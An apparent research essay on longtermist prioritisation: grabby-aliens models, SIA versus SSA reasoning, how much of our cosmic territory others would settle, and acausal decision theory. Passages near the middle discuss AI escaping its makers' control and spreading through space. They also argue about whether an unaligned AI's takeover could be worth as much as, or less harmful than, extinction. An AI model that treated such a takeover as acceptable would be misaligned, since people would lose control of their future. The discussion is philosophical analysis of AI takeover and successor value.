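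With so many hard steps, humans seem to have arrived strangely early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last 2,000 times as long. If planets around those stars can support advanced life, the T^n rule implies that nearly all civilisations will arise there in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

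They suggest that a deadline explains why we arose so early. Suppose some civilisations are "grabby", meaning that they expand fast, last long, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent others from arising there. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise in empty space, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have arisen before then.

The model has only three parameters. The number of hard steps is estimated from Earth's history, and the rate at which grabby civilisations appear is estimated from the assumption that our own date is typical of the dates at which they appear. The third parameter is their expansion speed. If they exist, they probably expand fast, because we see none of them and would probably see some of their regions from afar if they expanded slowly. If they expand at nearly the speed of light, we would rarely see them before they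 arrived, and we would not be here to observe them afterwards.

From this, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Since these civilisations would together fill space, r is close to 1. If our descendants left their share empty, the neighbours would take nearly all of it.

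*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether we would notice such neighbours, since a civilisation might expand without changing the look of its galaxies much. Hanson and colleagues also allow for this. We could then infer little about expansion speed from the empty sky, and astronomers might look for faint circular borders between settled and unsettled regions. But quiet neighbours would take up our territory just as loud ones would, so this objection doesn't lower r.

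### What we can learn from existing

No one can observe their own nonexistence, so it is unclear how much we can learn from our existence about how common civilisations are. Suppose you think it equally likely that civilisations arise on one planet in a million and that they arise on one in a billion. You then notice that a civilisation arose on your planet.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should reason as if you were a random pick from all possible observers. There are a thousand times as many observers like you if civilisations are common, so you should now favour that hypothesis by a thousand to one. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random pick from the actual observers in a chosen group, called the reference class. If the universe is big enough to contain someone like you under both hypotheses, and observers like you make up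 the same share of the reference class under each, your existence favours neither.

SIA alone would imply that civilisations are as common as possible, but the fact that we see none limits how common they can be. Let k be the expected number of civilisations that would have reached our galaxy by now. The chance that none has is about e^(−k), and SIA multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the number of observers like us, which is roughly proportional to k. The table shows how these two factors change the probabilities of four values of k that start out equally likely.

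| Expected arrivals by now (k) | Chance that nobody has arrived | Credence given the empty sky | Credence given the empty sky and SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 44% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 40% | 19% |
| 1 | 37% | 16% | 78% |
| 10 | 0.005% | Almost 0% | 0.1% |

Under SIA, civilisations are probably about as common as they can be without making it surprising that we see no others. This also makes the result robust, since adding forty more hypotheses, each with civilisations ten times rarer than the one before, barely changes the last column. Without SIA, those forty hypotheses would get about 95% of the credence, and we would almost certainly be alone. So if we accept SIA, we can mostly set aside the enormous uncertainty about the origin of life that is so important in Sandberg and colleagues' analysis.

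### From the frequency of civilisations to r

A 2019 model applies this reasoning to the actual universe. Its starting distribution for how often life begins is as wide as Sandberg and colleagues' but centred much lower, so life is rarer. It assumes that somewhere between one in ten thousand civilisations and all of them settle other galaxies, that settlers travel at 80% of the speed of light, and that most civilisations take about 4.5 billion years to evolve, as we did. It then counts the planets from which someone could already have reached us, updates on the fact that nobody has, and finally applies SIA.

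To estimate r, the model simulates the spread of civilisations from the Big Bang until about 60 billion years after it, using 100,000 random points to represent about 400 billion galaxies. The first civilisation to reach a point keeps it. On average, other civilisations already hold 95% of the reachable universe by the time our descendants arrive. According to the summary of the results, others would eventually reach around 70% of the remaining 5% if we did not settle it, which makes r about 0.7.

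Riché, whose Civ-Saturation Hypothesis depends on this number, uses 64% instead. Both figures come from the same work. Its main simulation gives 64%, with the other 36% staying empty, and the summary seems to round this up. The stated assumptions produce 64%, but there is some reason to round up, because the model was also run with other assumptions about when planets form, and SIA gives more weight to those under which civilisations are common.

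Changing those assumptions moves r less than one might expect. It is 49% if habitable planets formed early and civilisations evolve quickly, and 81% if planets formed late and civilisations evolve slowly. If ships can't regain speed on the way, r is 51%. As long as ships can keep up their speed, faster travel makes no difference to r. Faster aliens would have been more likely to reach us already, and since they haven't, they must be rarer. The model's author has little confidence in the exact inputs but thinks r is probably between 30% and 95%.

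These values are lower than r would be at the median frequency of civilisations. In that case, our descendants would be first to only 0.5% of the reachable universe, and others would eventually reach almost all of that, so r would be nearly 1. The average is lower because we would settle much more territory in emptier universes, which therefore get more weight.

In the formula for D, r should be an average weighted by how many galaxies we would settle in each case. For example, a crowded universe and a sparse one might be equally likely. In the crowded one, we would settle 1 galaxy, which others would otherwise take, so r is 100%. In the sparse one, we would settle 9 galaxies, of which others would otherwise take 3, so r is 33%. The simple average of r is 67%, but others would take only 4 of the 10 galaxies in total, so the right value is 40%.

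All these results assume that travel between galaxies is possible. If it isn't, civilisations could be very common without any of them reaching us. SIA favours worlds where many civilisations arise and few expand, which makes it less likely that we will expand. This affects the size of our future more than it affects r, since r only matters to the extent that our descendants settle anything.

### Cook's model and the red dwarfs

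In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), Tristan Cook compared SIA and SSA within a single model. The model has eight uncertain parameters, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest time any planet stays habitable, the fraction of civilisations that become grabby, and their expansion speed. Cook's main prior, chosen to resemble that of Sandberg and colleagues, gives about even odds that an average region the size of the observable universe would ever produce a civilisation like ours.

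Cook then updates on three facts: we appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, our planet is about 4.5 billion years into a habitable life of 5.5 billion years, and we see no grabby civilisations. A hypothesis gains weight in proportion to the number of civilisations that would observe these facts under SIA, or the share of all civilisations that would observe them under SSA.

Under SIA, Cook finds a less than 0.1% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, whether starting from an optimistic, middling or pessimistic view of how easily life evolves. If Earth never produces a grabby civilisation, others will fill most of the space it could have taken. Center on Long-Term Risk notes earlier findings by Lukas Finnveden, and by S. Jay Olson and Toby Ord, that SIA supports the existence of grabby civilisations.

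Under SSA, Cook is about 85% confident that there are no grabby civilisations in our future light cone, which is everything that light leaving Earth now could ever reach. This falls to 64% with the optimistic prior and rises to 92% with the pessimistic one.

Even a 64% chance of being alone would keep r small, because we would settle much more space if we were alone. Suppose there is an 85% chance that we could settle the whole reachable universe and that nobody else ever would. In the other 15% of cases, we would settle 5% of it, and others would settle nine tenths of that 5% if we didn't. Then r is about 0.8%. Lowering the chance of being alone to 64% raises r to only about 2.5%.

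Cook's SSA result contradicts the conclusion of Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly use the same rule. Under SSA, we should favour hypotheses that make us typical. If planets around red dwarfs (small, dim stars that can last for trillions of years) can support advanced life, then most civilisations should arise there in the far future, which would make us very atypical. Hanson and colleagues avoid this by supposing that aliens will settle space before most of those civilisations can arise. In Cook's model, the simpler explanation is that those planets aren't habitable.

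Planets around red dwarfs may well not be habitable. To be warm enough for liquid water, a planet must orbit close to the star, where one side may always face the star and flares may strip away the atmosphere. But life might survive these conditions. It might also arise on worlds covered by ocean, or in ways we haven't thought of.

Cook's result depends heavily on how long planets stay habitable. In a version with broad priors in which some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the chance that we are alone falls to 59%. It falls to 40% if we also drop the assumption that we would have seen an alien region from afar, and assume only that we aren't inside one. Someone certain that red dwarf planets can support advanced life should conclude that grabby civilisations probably lie in our future light cone.

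Cook also accuses Hanson and colleagues of switching reference classes. They compare us with civilisations on planets that last about as long as Earth when they count the hard steps, but with all civilisations when they show that we are early. If they used all civilisations for both, our living on a short-lived planet would itself be evidence against many hard steps, and much of the puzzle would disappear.

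Hanson replies in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that this only restates the original paper's point that, without an alien deadline, one has to accept either few hard steps or short-lived planets. Hanson thinks Cook's priors already favour both. The priors' medians for the number of hard steps are 0, 1 and 3, and their median for the longest habitable time is about 10 billion years, although the median planet lasts 5,000 billion years.

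Cook tried a prior with a median of 500 billion years, and the model still moved strongly towards short-lived planets. Hanson answers that about 60% of that result comes from cases with too few aliens to create a deadline. In those cases, only short-lived planets can explain why we are here so early.

Hanson is right that a deadline would explain our early arrival, and that Cook's model leaves little room for this explanation. But a planet can exist long after it stops being habitable, so a median lifetime of 5,000 billion years doesn't tell us how long planets can support advanced life. Hanson and Cook mostly agree about what follows from each assumption, but they disagree about how likely planets around red dwarfs are to support advanced life. Astronomers may be able to resolve that disagreement.

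### Another species from Earth

The settlers who replace us could also come from Earth. If a pandemic killed every human but no other animals, Earth would still have life, oxygen, complex cells and animals, so only the last of the candidate hard steps would have to happen again. Mills and colleagues report estimates that the biosphere, or at least land plants, will last another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years.

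Whether that is long enough depends on the average wait for a technological species. If that average is 100 billion years, the chance of another appearing within a billion years is 1%. If it is 10 billion years, the chance is about 10%. MacAskill's suggested 90% corresponds to an average wait of about 430 million years.

Some evidence suggests that the step to human-level intelligence is easy. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Mills and colleagues point out that crows use tools, that many animals solve problems, and that octopuses became intelligent although their last common ancestor with us was probably a simple worm. Researchers have found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks a precursor in other animals. Our ancestors may also have prevented other intelligent species from arising, or driven them extinct, by taking over the niche, and human extinction would remove that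 obstacle.

On the other hand, a technological species seems to have arisen on Earth only once. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, sees no fundamental reason why one couldn't have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, and therefore counts our origin as an unlikely step. But Mills and colleagues note that an industrial civilisation that ended long ago might have left no traces we could recognise today.

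We can't resolve this from the fossil record. Even if a civilisation took 430 million years to appear on average, there would be a 40% chance of seeing no earlier one in the 400 million years since oxygen reached suitable levels. We also can't treat our own origin as evidence that the step is easy, because only planets where it happened have anyone to ask the question. The record therefore fits an estimate of 1% as well as it fits MacAskill's 90%.

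A successor would also start later. As the universe expands, distant galaxies move out of reach, and a civilisation that leaves ten billion years from now will be able to reach only 15% of the volume we can. If the reachable volume shrinks at a constant percentage rate, a delay of one billion years reduces it by about a sixth.

Suppose aliens would take 10% of our territory, and there is a 30% chance of a successor from Earth that would take 80% of the rest. Then r is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.32, and the successor contributes more to r than the aliens do. If aliens would take 90%, the successor adds only about 2 percentage points. The chance of a successor therefore matters most to people who think we are alone, and they can't assume that r is close to 0 until they have estimated that chance.

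### Findings that could change the estimate

Mills and colleagues argue that there may be no hard steps, and that we arrived late in Earth's habitable life because Earth was unsuitable until recently. Humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere has reliably provided for only the last 9% of Earth's history. Fire needs about 88% of today's level.

Steps that appear to have happened only once were also not necessarily improbable. Other lineages may have made the same step and died out, or the first to succeed may have crowded out the rest. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired the machinery for photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once. Then they found an amoeba that seems to have done so independently about 100 million years ago. If it had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably never have known. Mills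 and colleagues claim to have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

If there are no hard steps, intelligence should be more common on planets like ours, which raises r. But the T^n rule then no longer applies, so we have less reason to think that humans are early. This weakens the argument from earliness to grabby aliens, which lowers r. Under SIA neither effect matters much, because civilisations are already about as common as they can be given that we see no others.

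Watson defends a smaller number of steps. Some changes took very long to have their full effect. Photosynthesis, for example, produced oxygen for perhaps half a billion years before much of it built up in the air. In Watson's version of the model, the average time of the last step is

**(n × T + Δ) / (n + 1)**

where T is the planet's habitable lifetime and Δ is the total delay. If T is 5.7 billion years and humans appeared 80% of the way through, n is 4 without any delay, but between 2 and 3 with a delay of 1.5 billion years. That is close to the point where the earliness puzzle begins to fade, so Watson's version weakens the case for an alien deadline even though it keeps the hard steps.

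Telescopes could help decide between these views. Watson thinks oxygen-producing photosynthesis was probably a hard step, and predicts that we will almost certainly not find living planets with oxygen-rich air. If there are no hard steps, most planets where life begins should develop such air, provided they stay habitable long enough. Oxygen alone would be weak evidence of life, since chemistry without life can also produce it, but oxygen together with methane would be strong evidence.

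Such a discovery would rule out many of the universes in which life is extremely rare, and so raise r for anyone who thinks we are probably alone. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is probably in our past, because the origin of life is by far the most uncertain factor. Learning that life begins easily would make the empty sky more worrying, because the obstacle would then be more likely to lie ahead, with civilisations dying out or never leaving home. If so, our descendants would probably settle nothing, whatever r is.

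Evidence about red dwarf planets could move someone who accepts SSA from thinking that we are probably alone to thinking that we probably aren't, but it would hardly affect someone who accepts SIA. That person would learn more from better estimates of when habitable planets formed, which could move r between about 50% and 80%.

Astronomical observations can't settle the choice between SIA and SSA, though that choice affects r more than any of these findings would. Critics of SIA object that it makes people nearly certain of a crowded universe just because a crowded universe has more people in it. Critics of SSA object that its answer depends on the reference class, and that nobody knows how to choose one.

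If we split our credence evenly between the two and weight the results by territory, r is about 4%. This is well below the simple average of 0.8% and 64%, which is about a third, because nearly all the territory at stake is in the universes where we are alone. Some decision theories raise the estimate by giving more weight to worlds where more agents like us face the same choice. Riché weights worlds this way and arrives at a best guess of 84%.

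## Comparing humans with whoever would come instead

Besides estimating how much of our territory others would settle, we have to ask whether they would use it well. This means comparing h with a, the average value per unit that other civilisations would produce, and m, the average value per unit that a misaligned AI would produce.

### How much better aliens would have to be

Leaving E and X aside, preventing extinction does harm when r·a is greater than h. If h is positive, we can divide both sides by h and by r, which gives

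**a/h > 1/r**

Aliens only slightly better than us don't meet this condition, because they would leave part of the territory empty. With the 2019 model's r of 0.64, they would have to produce more than 1.56 times as much value per unit as our descendants. With Riché's r of 0.84, the threshold is 1.19 times. For someone who thinks we are probably alone and sets r to 0.04, it is 25 times.

If a is negative, aliens strengthen the case for survival, because our descendants would keep them out. People who think h is negative should want humanity to survive only if aliens would be more than 1/r times as bad as we would.

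An easy mistake is to compare a successful humanity with an average alien civilisation, which is unfair to the aliens. As Will Aldred pointed out in a comment on Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), some alien settlers are presumably AIs that escaped their makers' control. Humans could also lose control of an AI after surviving every pandemic. Suppose there is a one in three chance of this, and that the AI spreads through space and produces nothing of value. Survival is then worth only two thirds of h, and the break-even ratio falls by a third, to 1.04 at an r of 0.64 and 0.79 at an r of 0.84. At the higher r, preventing a pandemic would do harm even if aliens did only 80% as well, on average, as a human-controlled future. That average has to include the aliens' own failures, though. If they lose control as often as we do and otherwise equal us, survival is still slightly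 better.

### Reasons to expect similar values

Under the mediocrity principle, we should treat our civilisation as typical unless we know something that sets it apart, so we would set a equal to h. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* gives two reasons why this might be roughly right. We may know too little about how a civilisation's ancestors affect its distant future, and becoming space-faring may be so difficult that only civilisations with similar ancestors manage it.

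Given the first reason, anyone who disagrees has to find a trait that makes humans unusual among civilisations, and then show that it would still affect what our descendants do in millions of years. Riché thinks we can hardly do the second, so humanity would have to be very unusual before we could move far from a = h.

For the second reason, Riché looks at the people who most influence what a civilisation does in space. They are the smallest group whose traits would give us 80% of the predictive power we would get from knowing everyone's. On Earth, they might be the ten most influential people in AI, or the top ten thousand if power is less concentrated.

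Riché argues that people in this position will have come out of a long series of contests, most with few winners. Life based on carbon and water probably produces civilisations faster than any other kind, so it should end up with most of the territory. The first species to reach space is probably a large-brained land animal that learns well from others of its kind. Within that species, regions with many people and plentiful energy gain power over the rest. Countries that reward science and trade then overtake their rivals, and companies that can afford enormous amounts of computing build the first powerful AI systems. Some civilisations that cooperate badly will have destroyed themselves along the way.

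Their cultures may also converge. Every large society has to deal with people who benefit from common projects without contributing, and with agents who deceive those they work for, so we can expect norms of fairness and honesty to be widespread. Pleasure and pain may have evolved elsewhere for the same reason as here, since an animal that enjoys food and fears injury leaves more young.

These contests select mostly for ability, however, and able people can want very different things. Reciprocity and reputation explain why a species would treat its trading partners well, but not why it would care about a farmed animal or a digital worker that can never return the favour. If such powerless beings turn out to be most of the population, how they are treated matters most, and that is also where convergence is weakest.

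Ignorance gives us no reason to favour a or h over the other, but it also can't show that they are nearly equal. If r is 0.84, someone who thinks a/h could be anything from 0.5 to 2 should conclude that survival could be worth anything from 0.58h to −0.68h. They are left with that range unless they accept the mediocrity principle, which lets them take 1 as their best guess for a/h and conclude that survival is worth 0.16h.

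### Reasons to expect aliens to do worse

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the values we would hold on reflection to depend partly on human culture and brain structure. If so, our descendants would be more likely than aliens to want what we would want on reflection. Several people who read a draft disagreed, and imagined that the values they would hold on reflection wouldn't depend on anything specifically human.

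This disagreement is partly about metaethics. If there are moral truths that any intelligent being can discover, aliens may discover them as easily as we do. If there are none, our standard of value comes from us, and other humans are more likely than aliens to share it. Even a modest credence in the second view favours humans. Suppose there is a 20% chance that aliens would produce nothing we would value on reflection, and that otherwise they would do as well as us. Then a is 0.8h, and if r is 0.84, preventing extinction is worth 0.33h instead of 0.16h.

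This argument is limited from an impartial standpoint, because aliens with strange tastes and good lives would still produce a lot of value. They would produce less than our descendants if they cared less about the welfare of others, or if they had no welfare themselves. Intelligence may not require sentience, and feelings may be an accident of our evolutionary history. If half of all civilisations had no feelings and created no beings that did, *a* would be half as large as otherwise. But those civilisations would also contain no suffering, which would count in their favour for someone who expects most lives to be bad.

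Tomasik, whom *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes at length, thinks it plausible that our replacements would be less compassionate. A species descended from bonobos might be kinder than us, but one descended from chimpanzees or killer whales might be much crueller. Humans also value compassion a lot, while a random species probably cares more about something else. Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that any species able to colonise space would have to be good at cooperating. Tomasik answered that it could also keep order through authoritarian rule or strong loyalty to a group that excludes everyone else.

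The human record is mixed. DiGiovanni notes that people have extended moral concern from their tribe to other humans and partly to animals, but also that factory farming has grown exponentially and that humans are more prone to planned aggression than most primates. We have no other civilisation to compare this record with. People are also likely to be biased in favour of their own species, which is a reason to be less confident that we would do better.

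If aliens would be worse, this matters more to pessimists about h than to optimists, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz show with a short derivation. Let a human future contain G units of good and B units of bad per unit of resources. Suppose the ratio of good to bad in an alien future is q times ours, and the total amount of good and bad is t times ours, with q and t both between 0 and 1. Then

**a = t × (G + B) × (qG/B − 1) / (qG/B + 1)**

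Suppose q is one half and t is 1. An optimist who expects 3 units of good and 1 of bad has an h of 2 and an a of 0.8. If r is 0.64, accounting for aliens lowers the value of preventing extinction for the optimist from 2 to about 1.5. A pessimist who expects 1 unit of good and 3 of bad has an h of −2 and an a of about −2.9, so at the same r, accounting for aliens raises the value from −2 to about −0.2. If r is 0.84, the value rises to 0.4, and the pessimist should want humanity to survive.

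The pessimist changes their mind only if aliens would produce about as much that matters as we would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think aliens would probably produce less, because their aims would often have nothing to do with ours. If t is 0.2, a is only about −0.6, and the pessimist's value stays near −1.6 when r is 0.64. So someone who expects aliens to be utterly strange can't also assume they would be terrible.

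### Selection for expansion

Buhler argues that civilisations whose values favour expansion will end up with more territory than the others, and that the same holds for groups within a civilisation. The economist Robin Hanson described the second process in 1998, saying that far out on a wave of colonisation, the settlers at the front will be those who value whatever keeps them there.

This affects h as well as a, since our own descendants would go through the same selection. People who worry about causing suffering would want to work out how to avoid it before leaving, while people who care only about creating happiness, or about growth itself, could leave at once. Buhler therefore suspects that the most powerful civilisations, possibly including ours, will care little about suffering.

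Nobody disputes that this effect exists, but it could be small, because patient altruists also have reason to gather resources first. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that settlers who want a galaxy of flourishing lives would expand nearly as fast as settlers who want territory for its own sake.

Selection between civilisations seems especially weak if they all travel at close to the speed of light. A civilisation expanding at 99% of that speed fills only about 3% more space in a given time than one expanding at 98%. A civilisation that spent ten thousand years on ethics before leaving would lose little space to its neighbours if the nearest were hundreds of millions of light years away.

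Within a civilisation, a short delay could matter much more, because a rival group might reach the next star first. Buhler expects this kind of selection to be much stronger unless someone fixes the civilisation's values early, for example by building an AI that enforces them. One commenter doubted that even this selection is strong, because the people now competing to control advanced AI seem more expansionist than average, but not drastically. Buhler replied that the race for space hasn't begun, so we shouldn't expect to see its effects yet.

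There might also be only one route to the most advanced technology. If that route involved creating minds that suffer, civilisations unwilling to create them would fall behind the others. Strong selection of any of these kinds would bring a and h closer together, mostly by making our descendants less like us. It would also make any improvements we make to our civilisation's values less likely to last.

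### Whether we can do better than a typical civilisation

In an online symposium in March 2025, one participant told Riché that a and h could hardly be similar, because we can steer the human future towards what we judge best but can't steer an alien one. Riché answered that the hypothesis is about the average value of each future, whoever controls it. The participant denied having misunderstood, and replied that the human future could go in many directions that differ widely in value, and that we can influence which one it takes.

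The objection is right that our efforts partly determine h, and when r·a is nearly as large as h, a small improvement in h makes preventing extinction proportionally much more valuable. With h and a both at 1 and r at 0.84, preventing extinction is worth 0.16. If our efforts raise h to 1.2, it is worth 0.36. But other civilisations presumably contain reformers too, and a already includes whatever they achieve. Our efforts give us an advantage only if we are better than those reformers at improving a civilisation, or if they would aim at something worse.

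MacAskill, who had some sympathy for the mediocrity principle, made a related point. Suppose our civilisation will produce a value of V, and that if everyone worked on it we could raise this to V+ or lower it to V−. A strict mediocrity principle would have to set the aliens' value equal to one of these three, and choosing V seems arbitrary. We should instead ask how our prospects compare with those of a randomly drawn civilisation, and if people can change the value of our future, we should be able to conclude that ours are quite a bit better or worse.

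Riché replied that the choice hardly matters if V+ and V− are within about 1% of V, and that the gap would become large only once we were much more certain about the effects of our actions, for instance if we were choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI. This answer protects the mediocrity principle but weakens the conclusion that Riché draws from it. If everyone's combined efforts could raise the value of the future by only 1%, then work on its quality would also achieve very little for now. With r at 0.84 and a equal to h, removing a 10% risk of extinction would be worth 1.6% of V, which is more than the 1% from improving quality.

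MacAskill also asked whether aliens could reduce the value of preventing extinction by more than a factor of ten. Riché agreed that a factor of ten was the most we could expect on current evidence. To expect a larger reduction, we would have to learn that the universe is more crowded than we think, or that another intelligent species would soon evolve on Earth. If a equals h, the value is 1 − r times what it would be in an empty universe, which is a reduction by a factor of about 3 when r is 0.64, 6 when r is 0.84 and 10 when r is 0.9.

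MacAskill's tenfold limit assumes that aliens are no better than us. If r is 0.84, aliens who do 15% better than us reduce the value of reducing existential risk by a factor of about 30, and aliens who do 20% better make it slightly negative. Anyone who accepts the limit therefore needs some confidence that we aren't a below-average civilisation.

### If a misaligned AI takes the space

A takeover by a misaligned AI that spreads is worth **m − r·a** per unit, relative to extinction that leaves space open to aliens. The takeover is worse than extinction if the AI would produce less value than the aliens it keeps out.

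*Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* uses this comparison to argue for more work on AI relative to other risks. Its author suggests that aliens would probably value fun and learning, because these helped our ancestors survive and would have helped theirs. In a reply, one reader estimated that preventing an AI takeover is about three times as good as preventing extinction, if aliens are as valuable as humans and the AI's future is worth nothing. The table gives the comparison for other values of a and m, with h = 1 and r = 0.64, assuming the AI is certain to spread.

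| Aliens (a) | AI (m) | Preventing extinction (h − r·a) | Preventing takeover (h − m) | Takeover compared with extinction (m − r·a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 1 | −0.64 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.75 | −0.39 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.36 | 1.5 | −1.14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.68 | 1 | −0.32 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1.32 | 1 | +0.32 |

In the last row, AI takeover is the lesser catastrophe, because a lifeless universe of machines is better than one full of miserable aliens. Another reader warned against being more than 90% confident about what the world would look like after an AI catastrophe, including whether the AI would keep aliens out. If the AI did spread, it might also destroy species that hadn't yet reached space, which would add to the harm.

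Estimates of m are as uncertain as estimates of a. Many people picture a misaligned AI as a maximiser of paperclips, which would make m close to 0. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett suspects that much of the belief that such futures have little value comes from this stereotype. An AI that does not share human preferences might still be conscious or create conscious beings. Barnett finds reasons both for and against thinking it would do so less than an aligned AI would, and tentatively concludes that aligning AI might make little difference to total welfare, though it would clearly be good for people alive now.

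Christiano answers part of this by distinguishing whether an AI can suffer or flourish from whether the things it wants would be good to bring about. He thinks the second matters far more for the long-run future, because an AI is unlikely to create many valuable experiences by accident if nobody is trying to create them. He compares a misaligned AI to an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe and maximises something like profit. We can't take for granted that such a future would be worthless, or that we should welcome it as we welcome the lives our children choose.

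Christiano calls an unaligned AI a good successor if handing it the world is better than a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. In an empty universe, m would have to be at least 0.9h. If aliens as good as us would settle 64% of the space after extinction, the gamble would be worth more, and m would have to be at least 0.96h.

Christiano thinks that some unaligned AIs would pass. The clearest example is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation of a planet like Earth and then takes over from its makers. If it came from the same range of possible civilisations as ours, it would be hard to say why it should count for less. Changing the size of the simulated planet by 10% surely wouldn't matter much. Nobody plans to build AI this way, but the example is a reason to think that m depends on how an AI came to have its values. Christiano guessed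 that choosing the right kind of unaligned AI could recover 25% of the value that would be lost without alignment, though further thought might move this to 0% or above 90%. Christiano would still much prefer an aligned AI, because people could then take their time before making any irreversible choice.

A future run by an AI could also be worse than nothing, because an indifferent AI would have no reason to care whether its sentient tools suffered. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that nearly all moral views would favour a future inspired by human values over one run by an AI with arbitrary values. People who focus on suffering are less sure. Vinding reports in *Thoughts on AI pause* that Tomasik gives only a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. Humans might create more minds that can suffer and more conflicts over values, while an AI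 with simple goals might leave most of space lifeless. The ranking of h and m therefore depends on whether an AI's indifference would do more harm than human motives would.

### War, trade and rescue

So far, the comparison has treated each civilisation as using its own territory in isolation. If our descendants survive in a crowded universe, they will eventually meet other civilisations, and the effects of that contact belong in E. Ord has said that civilisations could interact in many ways and that nobody knows which model is best.

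War between civilisations may be rare. By the time two of them meet, both will probably have reached the limits of technology, and neither may have an easy way to destroy a rival that holds many galaxies. Each would then get more of what it wants by bargaining than by fighting. But bargaining can also go badly, because a neighbour's threat to create suffering works only on a civilisation that wants to prevent it. Our descendants' compassion could therefore lead to suffering that nobody would otherwise have had a reason to create.

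The harm can matter even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a conflict that reduces value by 4 units for each unit of our territory. This lowers D by 0.2. If a and h are both 1, the value of preventing extinction falls from 0.36 to 0.16 when r is 0.64, and from 0.16 to −0.04 when r is 0.84.

Only the conflict that our presence adds should count, though. If we went extinct, our neighbours would expand into the gap and meet each other there, and might fight too. In a crowded universe, humanity's survival therefore changes who takes part in conflicts more than how many there are. If we have only one neighbour, any conflict happens because we survived. The benefits of trade should be counted in the same way.

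Those benefits could be large when two civilisations care about different things. Suppose an alien neighbour with as much territory as ours uses digital workers whose suffering is −1 per unit, and could halve this by using 2% of its resources. Our descendants could provide that 2% instead. If h is 1, they would lose 0.02 per unit and prevent 0.5 units of suffering. However, they would need a way to check that the aliens kept the agreement, and offering resources to prevent suffering could encourage others to create some to get those resources.

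Our descendants could also help beings who have nothing to trade, such as wild animals on other planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate that survival would relieve twice as much existing harm as it creates is an upper bound, because the universe may not contain enough suffering to occupy a quarter of all altruistic effort. Attempts to help could also have results that the person who hoped for them would oppose. Tomasik, who takes seriously the idea that fundamental physics contains suffering, expects that people who came to share this concern would be more likely to make physics livelier, which Tomasik would oppose.

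Rescuing animals is easiest in territory that no one else has settled, since in alien territory it would require payment or force. If r is high, another civilisation would eventually reach most of the planets that our descendants could help, so the value of our survival to the animals there depends on how much more our descendants would do for them than those settlers would.

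## Weighing acausal considerations

So far, D has included only what would follow from humanity's own survival. But the universe is probably much larger than the part we can see, and may be infinite. If so, it almost certainly contains people very like us, on planets very like Earth, who are deciding how hard to work on reducing existential risk. We can't affect them, but if they think as we do, our decision is evidence about theirs. This evidence gives us a reason to act under evidential decision theory (EDT), but not under causal decision theory (CDT).

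### Acting for every copy of yourself

In the Sleeping Beauty thought experiment, a woman goes to sleep on Sunday and a researcher tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday, forgets that day, and wakes again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is, and the probability she should give to tails is 1/2 under SSA and 2/3 under SIA.

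Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sidesteps this disagreement by asking what she should pay for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails. Someone offers her the coupon every time she wakes, and she makes the same choice each time because she can't tell the wakings apart. At a price of x pounds, she loses x once after heads and gains 1 − x twice after tails. If she adds up her gains, she expects ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x, or 1 − 1.5x, so she should buy at any price below 67p. If she averages them over the times she wakes, she expects ½(1 − x) − ½x, or ½ − x, so she should buy at any price below 50p. She treats the coin as fair in both cases, but adding makes her bet as if SIA were true, and averaging makes her bet as if SSA were true.

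Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) extends this to other problems. You start from the probabilities an outsider would give to each possible world, without updating on your own existence. You then choose as if you also controlled every decision linked to yours. A link counts if it is self-confirming, meaning that agents who believe in it make it true. Two identical players in a prisoner's dilemma who expect to choose alike will both cooperate. If they expected to choose differently, they would still reason identically and choose alike, so they would be wrong.

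This makes one odd result of SIA easier to accept. Armstrong discusses a philosopher who bets at odds of a trillion trillion to one that we live in the larger of two possible universes, because it would contain a trillion trillion times as many philosophers in the same position. Such confidence seems absurd as a belief about physics, but the bet makes sense for someone who cares equally about all those philosophers, because they all win if the universe is the larger one.

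In the Center on Long-Term Risk model, Cook uses the same idea to decide how much weight each possible universe deserves. For someone who adds up welfare, its "decision-worthiness" is

**credence in that universe × copies of us whose civilisations expand × territory each would control**

Someone who cares about average welfare also divides by the territory of all expanding civilisations.

As a simple case, suppose that the universe is equally likely to be sparse or crowded and that the copies of us are too far apart to compete for territory.

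| | Sparse universe | Crowded universe |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 50% | 50% |
| Copies of us | 1 | 1,000 |
| Units each copy would settle | 100 | 10 |
| Units others would settle in its place | 0 | 9 |
| Weight if we count only ourselves | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Weight if we count every copy | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × 1,000 × 10 = 5,000 |

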